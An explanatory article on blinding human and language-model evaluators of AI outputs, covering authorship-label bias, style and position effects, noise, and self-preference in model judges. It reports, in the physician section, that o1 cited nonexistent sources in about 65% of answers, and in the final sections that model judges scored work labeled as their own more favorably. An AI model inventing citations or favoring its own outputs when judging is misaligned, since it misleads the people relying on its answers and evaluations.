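# Blinding evaluators of AI outputs to authorship, model identity and style

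## What shapes a rating and what blinding removes

Blinding means withholding information that could influence a judgment until the judgment is complete. In drug trials, neither patients nor doctors know who received the placebo, and orchestras hold auditions behind a screen. When AI outputs are evaluated, blinding means hiding from the evaluator which person or AI model produced each output. Researchers use these evaluations to compare models with one another and with human professionals, so a rating that depends on the name attached to the work can mislead them about its quality.

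Suppose a manager asks for a two-page briefing on whether to renew a supplier's contract. She receives one version from a colleague and one from an AI system, knows who produced each, and has to say which did what she asked. The colleague's version is plain and accurate, while the AI version has clear headings and a confident tone but misstates the cost of leaving the contract early.

### The parts of a rating

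A simple sum can represent the rating that the manager gives to either version:

$$R = S + L + C + E$$

*S* stands for substance, the score a faultless evaluator would give based only on whether the briefing is correct, complete and what the manager asked for. *L* is the shift caused by the source label, a true or false statement shown to the evaluator about who or what produced the output. *C* is the effect of style cues, which are features of presentation, such as length, headings, lists or confident tone, that can change a rating without a change in content. *E* is the evaluator's own error in judging substance. For example, if the manager does not check the exit cost, she credits the AI version with a correct figure it does not contain.

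Whether a feature of an output counts as substance or style depends on the request. If the request was for two pages, a four-page briefing fails on substance, but if it set no limit, the extra length is a style cue. Such cases are common in professional work. A client who asks for slides, for example, is also asking for a readable layout, so the layout is part of the substance.

An invented example on a ten-point scale shows how the terms combine. The colleague's version deserves a 7 and receives it because the other terms are zero. The AI version deserves a 5. The manager subtracts 1 point because she distrusts AI writing, adds 1 for the neat presentation, and adds 1.5 because she overlooks the incorrect figure.

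| Conditions | AI version | Colleague's version | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source known | 5 − 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 6.5 | 7 | Colleague |
| Source hidden | 5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 7 | AI system |
| Source hidden, style effect removed | 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 | 7 | Colleague |
| Source hidden, style effect removed, figures checked | 5 | 7 | Colleague |

Hiding the source makes her choice worse here, because her distrust of AI happened to partly make up for what she overlooked. Blinding removes one influence on a rating, and whether the rating then reflects substance more closely depends on the influences that remain.

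The sum is also a simplification, because its terms can interact. For example, a label can change how heavily an evaluator weighs an error that anyone could verify. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked people and language models which of two passages better matched a literary style. One exercise banned the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke that rule nine times. Language models chose this version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was credited to a human. People chose it less often under the false label, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31. These counts are small and come from a single exercise.

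Style can also affect whether evaluators notice errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared their own careful checks of outputs with crowdworkers' error reports on the same outputs. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. In the manager's case, besides earning the AI version a point for presentation, the confident tone may be part of the reason she never checks the exit cost.

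### Which measure acts on which term

Withholding the label removes the explicit statement about the source, but the evaluator may still work out the source from the output itself. This is called identity leakage, and it can bring back the label term. If the manager recognizes the phrasing of the AI system she uses every day, some or all of her 1-point deduction returns.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the briefing example on a large scale in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built on real work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals from the relevant occupation received a request with its reference files and ranked unlabeled deliverables, some by human experts and some by models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team removed model names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. They acknowledge that graders may still have recognized the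 source, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

More recent protocols treat these traces in different ways. *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains AI agents for professional tasks, gives its automated judge a written rule never to infer a model's identity from style, filenames, metadata or self-description. The rule lists the leakage routes well but removes none of them, so it works only if the judge follows it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), an attempt to measure the economic value of AI work per unit of energy, masks the identities and passes both deliverables through a shared pipeline that extracts sanitized content. Its judge still receives rendered images of the documents, so layout can affect the verdict.

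Style controls act on *C*. An analyst can estimate the effect of style statistically and subtract it from the scores, or an editor can rewrite all outputs in the same style before anyone judges them. Rewriting may also reduce leakage, because a feature like the em dash can affect two terms. A rater may dislike dashes themselves, or may take them as a sign of AI authorship and lower the score for that reason.

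None of these measures corrects the manager's belief that the exit cost is right. To correct it, someone has to check the contract. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) defines an "ideal judgment" as the one that a given judge would have made without unwanted bias, and states that even this judgment is not necessarily correct.

When an evaluator judges only whether an output is correct, two rates describe the error term. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs the evaluator accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If half of a model's answers are correct, this judge accepts 0.9 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 60% of them. If 90% are correct, it accepts 0.9 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 84%. The judge therefore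 overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger model's. Hiding the model's name corrects neither figure, but estimating the two rates on a sample with trusted human labels makes a correction possible.

The effect of blinding depends on how much room the task leaves for judgment. In medicine, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reviewed comparisons between trials with blinded and unblinded outcome assessors. When objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, the difference was negligible, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (1 means no difference). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes the ratio was 0.64, meaning that unblinded assessors reported larger benefits, but this figure comes from one study with a wide confidence interval (0.43 to 0.96). A separate review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies that made the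 comparison within the same trials and concluded, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits. Whether a briefing "did what was asked" is closer to a subjective outcome than to a blood test, so blinding probably matters there too, but the size of the medical effect does not carry over.

### Evaluators, formats and the order of presentation

An evaluator can be a person or a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) used as a judge to score or compare outputs. The sum applies to both, though the sizes of the terms can differ. Much of the appeal of automated judging is that expert time is expensive. In GDPval, human experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained for the purpose agreed with the experts on 66%. Agreement with people is a limited test of a grader, because one that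 copied the experts' biases would also score well.

The two main evaluation formats are absolute scores and pairwise comparisons. An absolute score places one output on a fixed scale. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 such scores from experienced workers, on a scale from 1 to 9 where 7 or more meant that the output was usable without edits. In a pairwise comparison, the main format in GDPval, the evaluator sees two outputs for the same task and chooses the better one. If each rating is treated as a sum, a comparison depends on the difference between two ratings, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. For example, a manager who takes a point off every briefing will still choose the same one. Differences in style still affect the choice, and they may be the most visible differences when the outputs are otherwise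 similar.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues measured how style affects pairwise comparisons and absolute scores by four language-model judges. When they rewrote the response a judge had liked less to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under absolute scoring. When two responses matched in quality and differed only in such features, Llama 3.3 70B gave them identical scores 93.2% of the time but declared a tie in only 3.2% of direct comparisons. However, absolute scores can miss small but real differences, and evaluators use the scale differently. The judges were also openly available models that newer systems have since overtaken, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

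An evaluator who favors whichever version comes first will do so even without knowing who wrote it, so order of presentation needs a separate precaution. If the AI version always comes second, this bias will look like a preference for human work. *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, had the model Gemini-3-pro compare human edits with AI edits. The human version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second.

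Other tests swap the order of two outputs and count how often the judge's preference changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the much smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct. More capable judges are more consistent, but order still affects them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the strong judge MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

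Studies with human raters also randomize the order of responses. Mertens and colleagues showed the model responses in a fixed order for the first 12,640 ratings and in random order for the other 48,205. For each tenfold increase in task time, the log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.36 in the fixed-order data and by 0.24 in the randomized data. The two sets come from different periods, so order may not explain the whole gap.

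What randomization achieves is easiest to see in a formula from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026). Let *s*(*c*, *r*) be an evaluator's score when the better reply *c* comes first and the worse reply *r* second, with positive values favoring the first position. The two orders together give a content part and an order part:

$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}[s(c,r) - s(r,c)], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}[s(c,r) + s(r,c)]$$

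If the score is 3 when the better reply comes first and 1 when the worse reply comes first, the content part is 1 and the order part is 2. The evaluator favors the first reply both times, but more strongly when it is the better one. In the evaluator this work examined, the order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. Randomizing the order spreads the order part evenly across the data but doesn't remove it from individual scores.

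Showing every pair in both orders cancels the effect of order from the average. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) points out that when order alone decides the choice, each text wins once, which pulls the result toward 50% and can make a real preference look weaker than it is.

Position bias also affects absolute scoring when the judge works from a rubric, because the rubric lists the score options in an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that language-model judges favor certain positions in that list. Balancing the positions brought the scores detectably closer to human ones in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for the judges with the strongest position bias. The other four cases were inconclusive.

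### Bias and noise

Everything so far concerns bias, which shifts ratings consistently in one direction. Ratings also contain noise, the scatter from mood, attention and chance, which averages out over many independent judgments.

In the earlier example, the AI briefing deserves a 5, but the manager, knowing its source, rates it 6.5. If many managers share her leanings and their individual scores scatter around 6.5 by about 2 points, the average of *n* independent scores scatters by 2/√*n*, which is 1 point with four managers and 0.2 points with a hundred. The average from a hundred managers would therefore be close to 6.5, still 1.5 points too high, or close to 7.5 if they didn't know the source. Adding raters reduces the scatter of the average but doesn't remove the error they share, while blinding changes the value that the average approaches.

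Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, make the same separation for language-model judges. They write each score as a sum of the tested model's average, the difficulty of the question, chance variation in the model's answer, the judge's habitual leniency or strictness, and a remainder. With *n* questions, one answer to each and one judge, the noise in the final score has the variance

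$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}} + \sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{remainder}}}{n}$$

while the variance due to the choice of judge does not contain *n* at all. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B on a benchmark of 80 questions, their estimates give a noise term of (1.530 + 0.266 + 1.486)/80, or about 0.04, and a judge term of 0.95. Adding questions would reduce the smaller number and leave the larger one alone. Rotating through a panel of five judges cancels their average differences from one another, but a bias that all five share stays in the panel's average.

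Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. The judge in *MEDit-Bench* gave the same verdict in 83% to 87% of repeated runs with the videos in the same order, but its results moved by 35.4 percentage points when the order changed. In the jury experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, adding votes to a majority decision did not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges' errors were not independent. For example, ten managers who all skip the contract's exit clause can make the same mistake when rating the AI briefing and outvote the one manager who read the clause.

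## How authorship labels change human ratings

The manager took a point off the AI briefing because of its source. This is an example of attribution bias, a change in a rating caused by the source label alone. Researchers measure this bias in real evaluators by showing them identical texts under different labels and comparing the ratings.

### The three-condition design

Suppose people choose between a human text and an AI text, both correctly labeled, and 60% choose the human one. The human text may be better, or the label may have influenced them. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning participants to read the same two texts with no labels, true labels, or swapped labels. Each person normally sees a pair under only one condition, because someone who saw it again with the labels reversed would guess the study's purpose.

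In terms of the earlier sum, let *D* be the AI text's lead over the human text from substance, style cues and evaluator error together, and let *b* be the extra credit that a human label brings compared with an AI label. The AI text's total lead is then

$$\text{no label: } D \qquad \text{true labels: } D - b \qquad \text{swapped labels: } D + b$$

Subtracting the true-label lead from the swapped-label lead leaves 2*b*. Text quality cancels out because *D* is the same in both. The bias counts twice because swapping moves the human label from one text to the other. Researchers can't observe these leads directly, so they report how many percentage points more often people choose the AI text when the labels are swapped than when they are true.

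That subtraction doesn't use the unlabeled group, which shows people's preference between the texts when there are no labels. The design can't show whether people mark AI work down or human work up, because both labels always appear together. It also measures the effect only if participants notice and believe the labels.

### A test with literary exercises

Haverals and Martin's full experiment used 30 exercises like the banned-letter one described earlier. The human versions came from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote the AI versions by rewriting a plain telling from the book according to a short instruction, such as to turn it into science fiction. Each of 556 people compared five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. The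 unlabeled group saw no mention of AI in the task.

People chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. Each share has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The difference between the true-label and swapped-label shares, 13.7 points, is the attribution bias. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered the share by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by a similar 6.2. A shift of this size can change a study's conclusion, since GPT-4 had a small but statistically significant lead without labels and no lead with true labels.

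All three groups read the same passages, so differences in length or vocabulary cannot explain the shift. Familiarity with the book doesn't explain it either. About 8% of participants had read it, and the shift remained when Haverals and Martin excluded readers who knew the work.

The shift varied widely between styles. It reached 33 points for an exercise built on the sense of touch, while for science fiction, people chose the AI passage slightly less often when it was falsely labeled as human-written than when it was correctly labeled. Only about 30 people judged each style in each condition, so chance alone can move a single style's result by about 25 points either way. The average is therefore much more informative than the ranking of styles.

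The wording of the labels is a more serious concern. One label was "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other was "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so the human label also brought a named author and the prestige of a published translation. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The bias was similar in size both times. But they ran these repetitions only on language models, so we can't tell from their data how much of the human participants' bias came from Queneau's name.

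The main experiment also included 13 language models as judges. They chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between true and swapped labels, 34.3 points, was their bias, which was 2.5 times that of the human participants. Each model showed a larger bias than the human average. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier. In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points.

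Unlike the human participants, the models gave reasons for their choices. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations from the second experiment. In each pair, one model discussed the same two passages, first with true labels and then with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. The reasons changed too. In a Cockney dialect exercise from the first experiment, models praised Wright's heavy phonetic spelling under the true labels, but Claude Sonnet 4 called her version "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped.

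When both explanations in a pair discussed whether a passage obeyed the formal rule of its style, the argument switched to favor the other passage in 30.1% of cases, compared with 9.0% when both discussed clarity. Depending on the criterion, between 85% and 97% of the switches favored the passage labeled as human. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so the explanations show how a biased choice gets justified but may be weak evidence of what produced it. They also show that a plausible written rationale is no evidence that a judge ignored the label.

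### Rephrasing, news summaries and persuasive writing

The same three conditions produced larger shifts on writing closer to ordinary office work. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) took 200 human-written texts each from introductions to Wikipedia articles, short summaries of news stories, and paragraphs arguing for a position on a controversial topic. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B then rephrased each introduction, summarized each news story and argued for each position, at about the same length as the human texts.

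Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose the better text in each pair. They judged introductions on readability, summaries on relevance and clarity, and persuasive paragraphs on support for the argument. Three workers judged each of 600 pairs per task and condition, for 16,200 judgments. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text, with results from Haverals and Martin for comparison.

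| Task and evaluators | No label | True labels | Swapped labels | Shift from true to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Literary style, language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Rephrasing, people | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries, people | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive writing, people | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

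Raters chose the AI text about two thirds to three quarters of the time when the labels were swapped, and well under half the time when the labels were true. The "over 30%" preference for human labels in the paper's abstract is a relative figure. For rephrasing, the human text's share of choices rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with true ones, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third of the starting value.

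The labels here were "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", with no author's name. People therefore show a label effect even when the human label carries no literary prestige. This partly answers, for people, the question that Haverals and Martin could settle only for models.

Before choosing, the unlabeled group also guessed which text a human had written. They were wrong 49.9% of the time for rephrasing and 50.1% for persuasive writing, about what chance would produce, but only 43.1% of the time for news summaries. With about 1,800 guesses per task, the news result is better than chance, so the paper's general statement that raters could not tell the texts apart fits only two of the three tasks. Guessing first also made this group think about authorship, so their choices may reflect their own suspicions. The comparison between true and swapped labels avoids this problem because it doesn't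 use the unlabeled group.

These shifts were more than twice as large as the 13.7 points for literary exercises, perhaps partly because the texts were closer in quality. When two summaries are nearly as good as each other, *D* is close to zero and even a small *b* can decide the choice. Queneau's exercises often differ sharply from GPT-4's, so there are fewer choices that a label could change. The raters' working conditions may also matter. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $0.42 and $0.60 for a task that took three to four minutes, and someone reading quickly has more reason to rely on the label. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but both suggest that the size of a shift depends on the particular texts and raters, and that the manager's deduction could be larger or smaller than any figure in the table.

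### Short fiction and a null result

A label effect does not appear in every experiment. Todasco and Cesare (2026) preregistered their study, *Know Your Author*, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story with a human writer's name, Claude's name or no author line, and rated it from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend it.

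The average of the four ratings was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically significant. AI aversion doesn't easily explain why readers rated the stories lowest when they had no author information. Todasco and Cesare point out that the unlabeled version dropped the author line entirely, so it differed from the labeled versions in more than the stated source.

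The small sample may well explain this result. The analysis covered 254 people across three conditions. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.6 points for the gap between the human and AI labels. That range includes no effect, a small advantage for the AI label, and a penalty for it of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. If the true gap were 0.2 points, a study would need roughly 800 readers per label to detect it four times out of five.

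A larger experiment on short fiction, *Bot or not* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, did find an effect. Newspapers reported in August 2026 that the study had more than 2,500 readers. In the first experiment, each participant read one of six short stories, three from literary journals and three from ChatGPT. The researchers told half the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones, but also rated stories higher when they believed a human had written them. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), AI stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings.

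The headline total of 2,587 participants includes 905 people who took part in two further experiments on guessing the source, so the label experiment was smaller. LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek press report on the study, gives 1,682 participants for the label experiment, while the preprint's abstract gives 1,498. On either figure, each label had roughly 750 to 840 readers, close to the number needed to detect a small gap.

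Genre explains the difference less well, because several other studies of fiction and creative writing found that labels affect readers' judgments. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports that stories labeled as AI-written got lower ratings, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Do people like scripts written by humans or AI better* summarizes a May 2023 survey of 260 US adults, who enjoyed identical stories more when they believed humans had written them. That sample was as small as Todasco and Cesare's. Estimates from small samples vary widely around the true effect, so one study can detect an effect that another of the same size misses.

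People may also have grown used to AI writing since the earlier experiments. Haverals and Martin, who ran their experiment between April and June 2025, found a smaller shift than Zhu and colleagues, who generated their AI texts in August 2024. But the two studies used different texts, questions and participants, so the difference is weak evidence of change over time. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (January 2026) described research in which people still judged identical creative writing as less authentic and enjoyable when they believed AI had helped to write it.

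A simpler possibility is that many readers hardly notice a label on a single text. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of the 300 people recruited could not correctly say who the author was supposed to be, even though the author line was directly above the story. Among those who read one of the stories under the human label, 27% failed the question, compared with 12% elsewhere. The analysis excluded everyone who failed, which could slightly upset the balance created by random assignment. In a pairwise comparison, by contrast, the two labels appear side by side, which draws attention to the difference.

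Authorship labels can have little average effect even when responses differ clearly with what people believe about the source. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a real photo or a matching AI image, in some versions with a photo credit or AI label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. But participants remembered the photo's origin poorly, and many thought that even the real photo was synthetic. Demand was about 10 percentage points lower among those who believed the image was AI-generated, even when the photo was real. The researchers assigned the images and labels at random but could not assign beliefs, so people who suspect AI may differ from the rest in other ways.

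### When physicians knew the source

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) seems to directly compare ratings with and without blinding. Five hospital physicians used GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for medical questions, and rated answers to difficult clinical questions on a five-point scale. The median rating of the models' answers was 4.0 whether or not the physicians knew the source (*p* = 0.90).

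But the two stages differed in much more than the label. In the open stage, the physicians put their own questions to each model, could ask up to ten in a row, and decided when to stop. In the blinded stage, they submitted new cases to researchers, who queried the models and added one answer by a human researcher. The researchers then gave all four answers the same layout, length and writing style.

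Any of these differences could have hidden a label effect. For example, follow-up questions may have made the open-stage answers more useful, while knowing that a model had written them may have lowered their ratings, and the two effects could have canceled out. The sources cited in the answers did differ, with 99% relevant to the case in the open stage and 86% in the blinded one. The study also had only five physicians, and by the paper's own calculation it could reliably detect a gap of about half a point if ratings varied by a typical amount. The study therefore found similar satisfaction under two ways of using the models, but it does not estimate attribution bias.

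Blinding allowed a fairer comparison between humans and models within the second stage. The physicians knew that one of the four answers came from a person but not which. They rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. In both stages, their ratings had little to do with citation quality. About 65% of the sources o1 cited did not exist, but the physicians were no less satisfied with its answers.

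In the open stage, the physicians also knew which of the three models had written each answer. This could affect ratings, since a doctor may trust a medical system more than a general chatbot. But each model wrote its own answers, so a difference in scores could reflect the model's reputation, the quality of its answers, or both. To isolate the effect of a model's name, researchers would have to show different people the same answer under different model names. Haverals and Martin, Zhu and colleagues, Todasco and Cesare, and Sears and Weisberg all compared human authorship with AI authorship in their experiments on people. Their labels sometimes included GPT-4, ChatGPT or Claude, but always as the alternative to a human. The 13.7-point bias therefore can't be assumed to apply when people compare two AI systems, where they might favor a familiar brand or have no preference.

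### Why a label changes a rating

One explanation is that people expect AI writing to be worse and read it accordingly. Sears and Weisberg favor this view, writing that "people actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse" (quoted in The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*). Response times in Haverals and Martin's experiment are consistent with this explanation. Participants took about 90 seconds per choice with labels and 116 seconds without, so they may have used the labels as a shortcut.

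Zhu and colleagues considered whether people distrust AI because it invents facts. A model is less likely to invent facts when rephrasing a paragraph than when building an argument, yet the label effect was about the same in both tasks. The researchers also checked a sample of the AI texts and noticed no invented facts. A more general expectation of lower quality could still contribute to the bias. A study could test this by changing what readers expect of the AI and checking whether the bias shrinks. The "award-winning AI" label came close to such a test, and the bias remained, but the label was shown only to language models.

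Perceived effort may also explain why labels change ratings, since people often value work more when they think it took longer. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers estimated that the same story had taken 148 minutes to write under the human label, 75 minutes with no label and 6 minutes under the AI label. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses. Within the AI-labeled group, people who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37.

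That correlation doesn't show that perceived effort causes enjoyment, since readers who enjoy a story may conclude that it must have taken a long time. The overall ratings are also hard to reconcile with a strong effect of perceived effort. For one of the two stories, Todasco and Cesare's model implies that the AI label should have lowered enjoyment by about 1 point compared with the human label, by reducing perceived effort. Enjoyment hardly changed, so the AI label would need to have raised it by about 1.1 points in some other way. A simpler explanation is that much of the link between perceived effort and enjoyment isn't causal. The researchers suggest manipulating perceived effort directly, for instance by varying how long readers are told a story took.

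Raters' attitudes to AI have the most consistent support as an influence on the label effect, because two independent studies found similar patterns. In Todasco and Cesare's data, people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story labeled as human-written than one labeled as AI-written, and the difference disappeared among people with a high opinion. The human label's advantage shrank by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale for each standard deviation increase in positive attitudes to AI. LiFO reports a similar pattern in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, where people with more favorable views of AI tended to give higher ratings to stories labeled as ChatGPT's.

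This would help explain why average effects differ between studies, since the average depends on who takes part. A panel of AI enthusiasts might show no penalty and a panel of professional writers a large one. But experience with AI writing tools doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias. In Haverals and Martin's labeled groups, 55% of participants used them at least weekly, and the groups as a whole still favored the human label.

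Attitudes toward AI also don't fully explain the ratings, since a reader may dislike AI because she expects poor work or thinks that it took no effort. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people are also reluctant to give up their creative and intellectual superiority, but did not test this. If the manager with the two briefings made her deduction because of low expectations, a record of accurate AI briefings might reduce it, but better AI work would not change it if she values the hours a colleague put in.

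## Labels and self-preference in language-model judges

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, authorship labels shifted the choices of language models 2.5 times as much as those of people. A language-model judge may also have written one of the outputs it is judging, which is rarely true of human raters. Suppose the manager asks an AI system to pick the better of her two briefings, one of which it wrote. If it rates its own briefing higher than the quality warrants, it shows self-preference.

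A label could cause self-preference by showing a language-model judge which briefing is its own. The text could also cause it without a label, for example through familiar phrasing or a conclusion that the judge shares. Hiding the label can remove only the label's effect, so its value depends on how much of the bias the label causes.

### Story plans with no writing style

Texts by different models differ in both style and quality, which makes a judge's preference for its own text hard to interpret. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked the 20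 it considered most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times.

None of the selections contained the selecting model's own phrasing, but the models still chose differently. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. They scored originality, coherence, how much the constraints depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. On average, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may simply have chosen well.

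To separate favoritism from quality, Chae and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each judge, selector and selection its own baseline:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S \cdot \text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

The variable *self* is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise. The *u* term accounts for a judge's leniency, *v* for the general quality of a model's selections, and *w* for anything specific to one selection. The coefficient β<sub>S</sub> measures how much more favorably judges rate their own selections.

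With all ten judges, β<sub>S</sub> was 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.23. However, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two adjacent values. Without these two judges, β<sub>S</sub> was 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06). The only significant effect left was on originality, where judges scored their own selections 0.13 points lower.

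A judge that doesn't distinguish good selections from bad ones can look biased toward itself. If it gives every selection a 6, including its own, and other judges rate those of its own poorly, the regression predicts a lower score from this judge and counts the difference as self-preference.

Excluding judges can also create an apparent effect, so Chae and colleagues reran the analysis with all ten and allowed the self effect to differ between judges. The estimate was still 0.18, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The data are therefore consistent with either no average self-preference or a modest one. The effects varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so individual judges may well have favored or penalized their own work even if the average was zero.

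### "Your own selection"

The second experiment added labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs consisting of one of its own selections and one by another model that it had scored almost equally when blinded. They then showed the judge each selection separately, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it. These were the average scores:

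| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression for this experiment separates the label from the actual source:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L \cdot \text{label} + \beta_A \cdot \text{actual} + \beta_{LA}(\text{label} \times \text{actual}) + u_{\text{judge}} + w_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

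Both variables are 1 for "own" and 0 for "other". The label coefficient β<sub>L</sub> was 0.43 (*p* < 0.001), which is the difference between 4.91 and 4.48 in the bottom row. The coefficient for the actual source was 0.02 and the interaction was −0.01, neither distinguishable from zero. The interaction measures whether the label's effect differed for the judge's own selections. The near-zero effect of the actual source confirms that the pairs were well matched, but it isn't new evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had picked pairs that the judge had already scored equally.

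Six of the ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than with no label, and lower scores under the "other" label. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only clear change was higher scores under "own". For GPT-5.5, it was lower scores under "other". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, with the larger drop under "other". Averaging the published figures over all ten judges gives an increase of about 0.15 points under "own" and a decrease of about 0.28 under "other". Most of the gap between the two labels is therefore a penalty for outputs credited to another model, and removing only the words "your own" from an evaluation would leave that penalty in place.

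A similar effect appeared in longer texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a common style before the judges scored them. On a 10-point scale, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

### Model names

The phrase "your own selection" doesn't name a model. A real name also brings in the model's reputation, whose influence is easy to confuse with self-preference. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then chose the best post for each title when the posts had no labels, true labels or false labels.

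As a judge, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% when the label credited them to Claude. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name and 18.5% when the label credited them to Gemini. These results suggest that both judges favored the name "Claude" and marked down the name "Gemini". In a test with only true labels, Claude would have seemed to favor itself and Gemini to undervalue itself.

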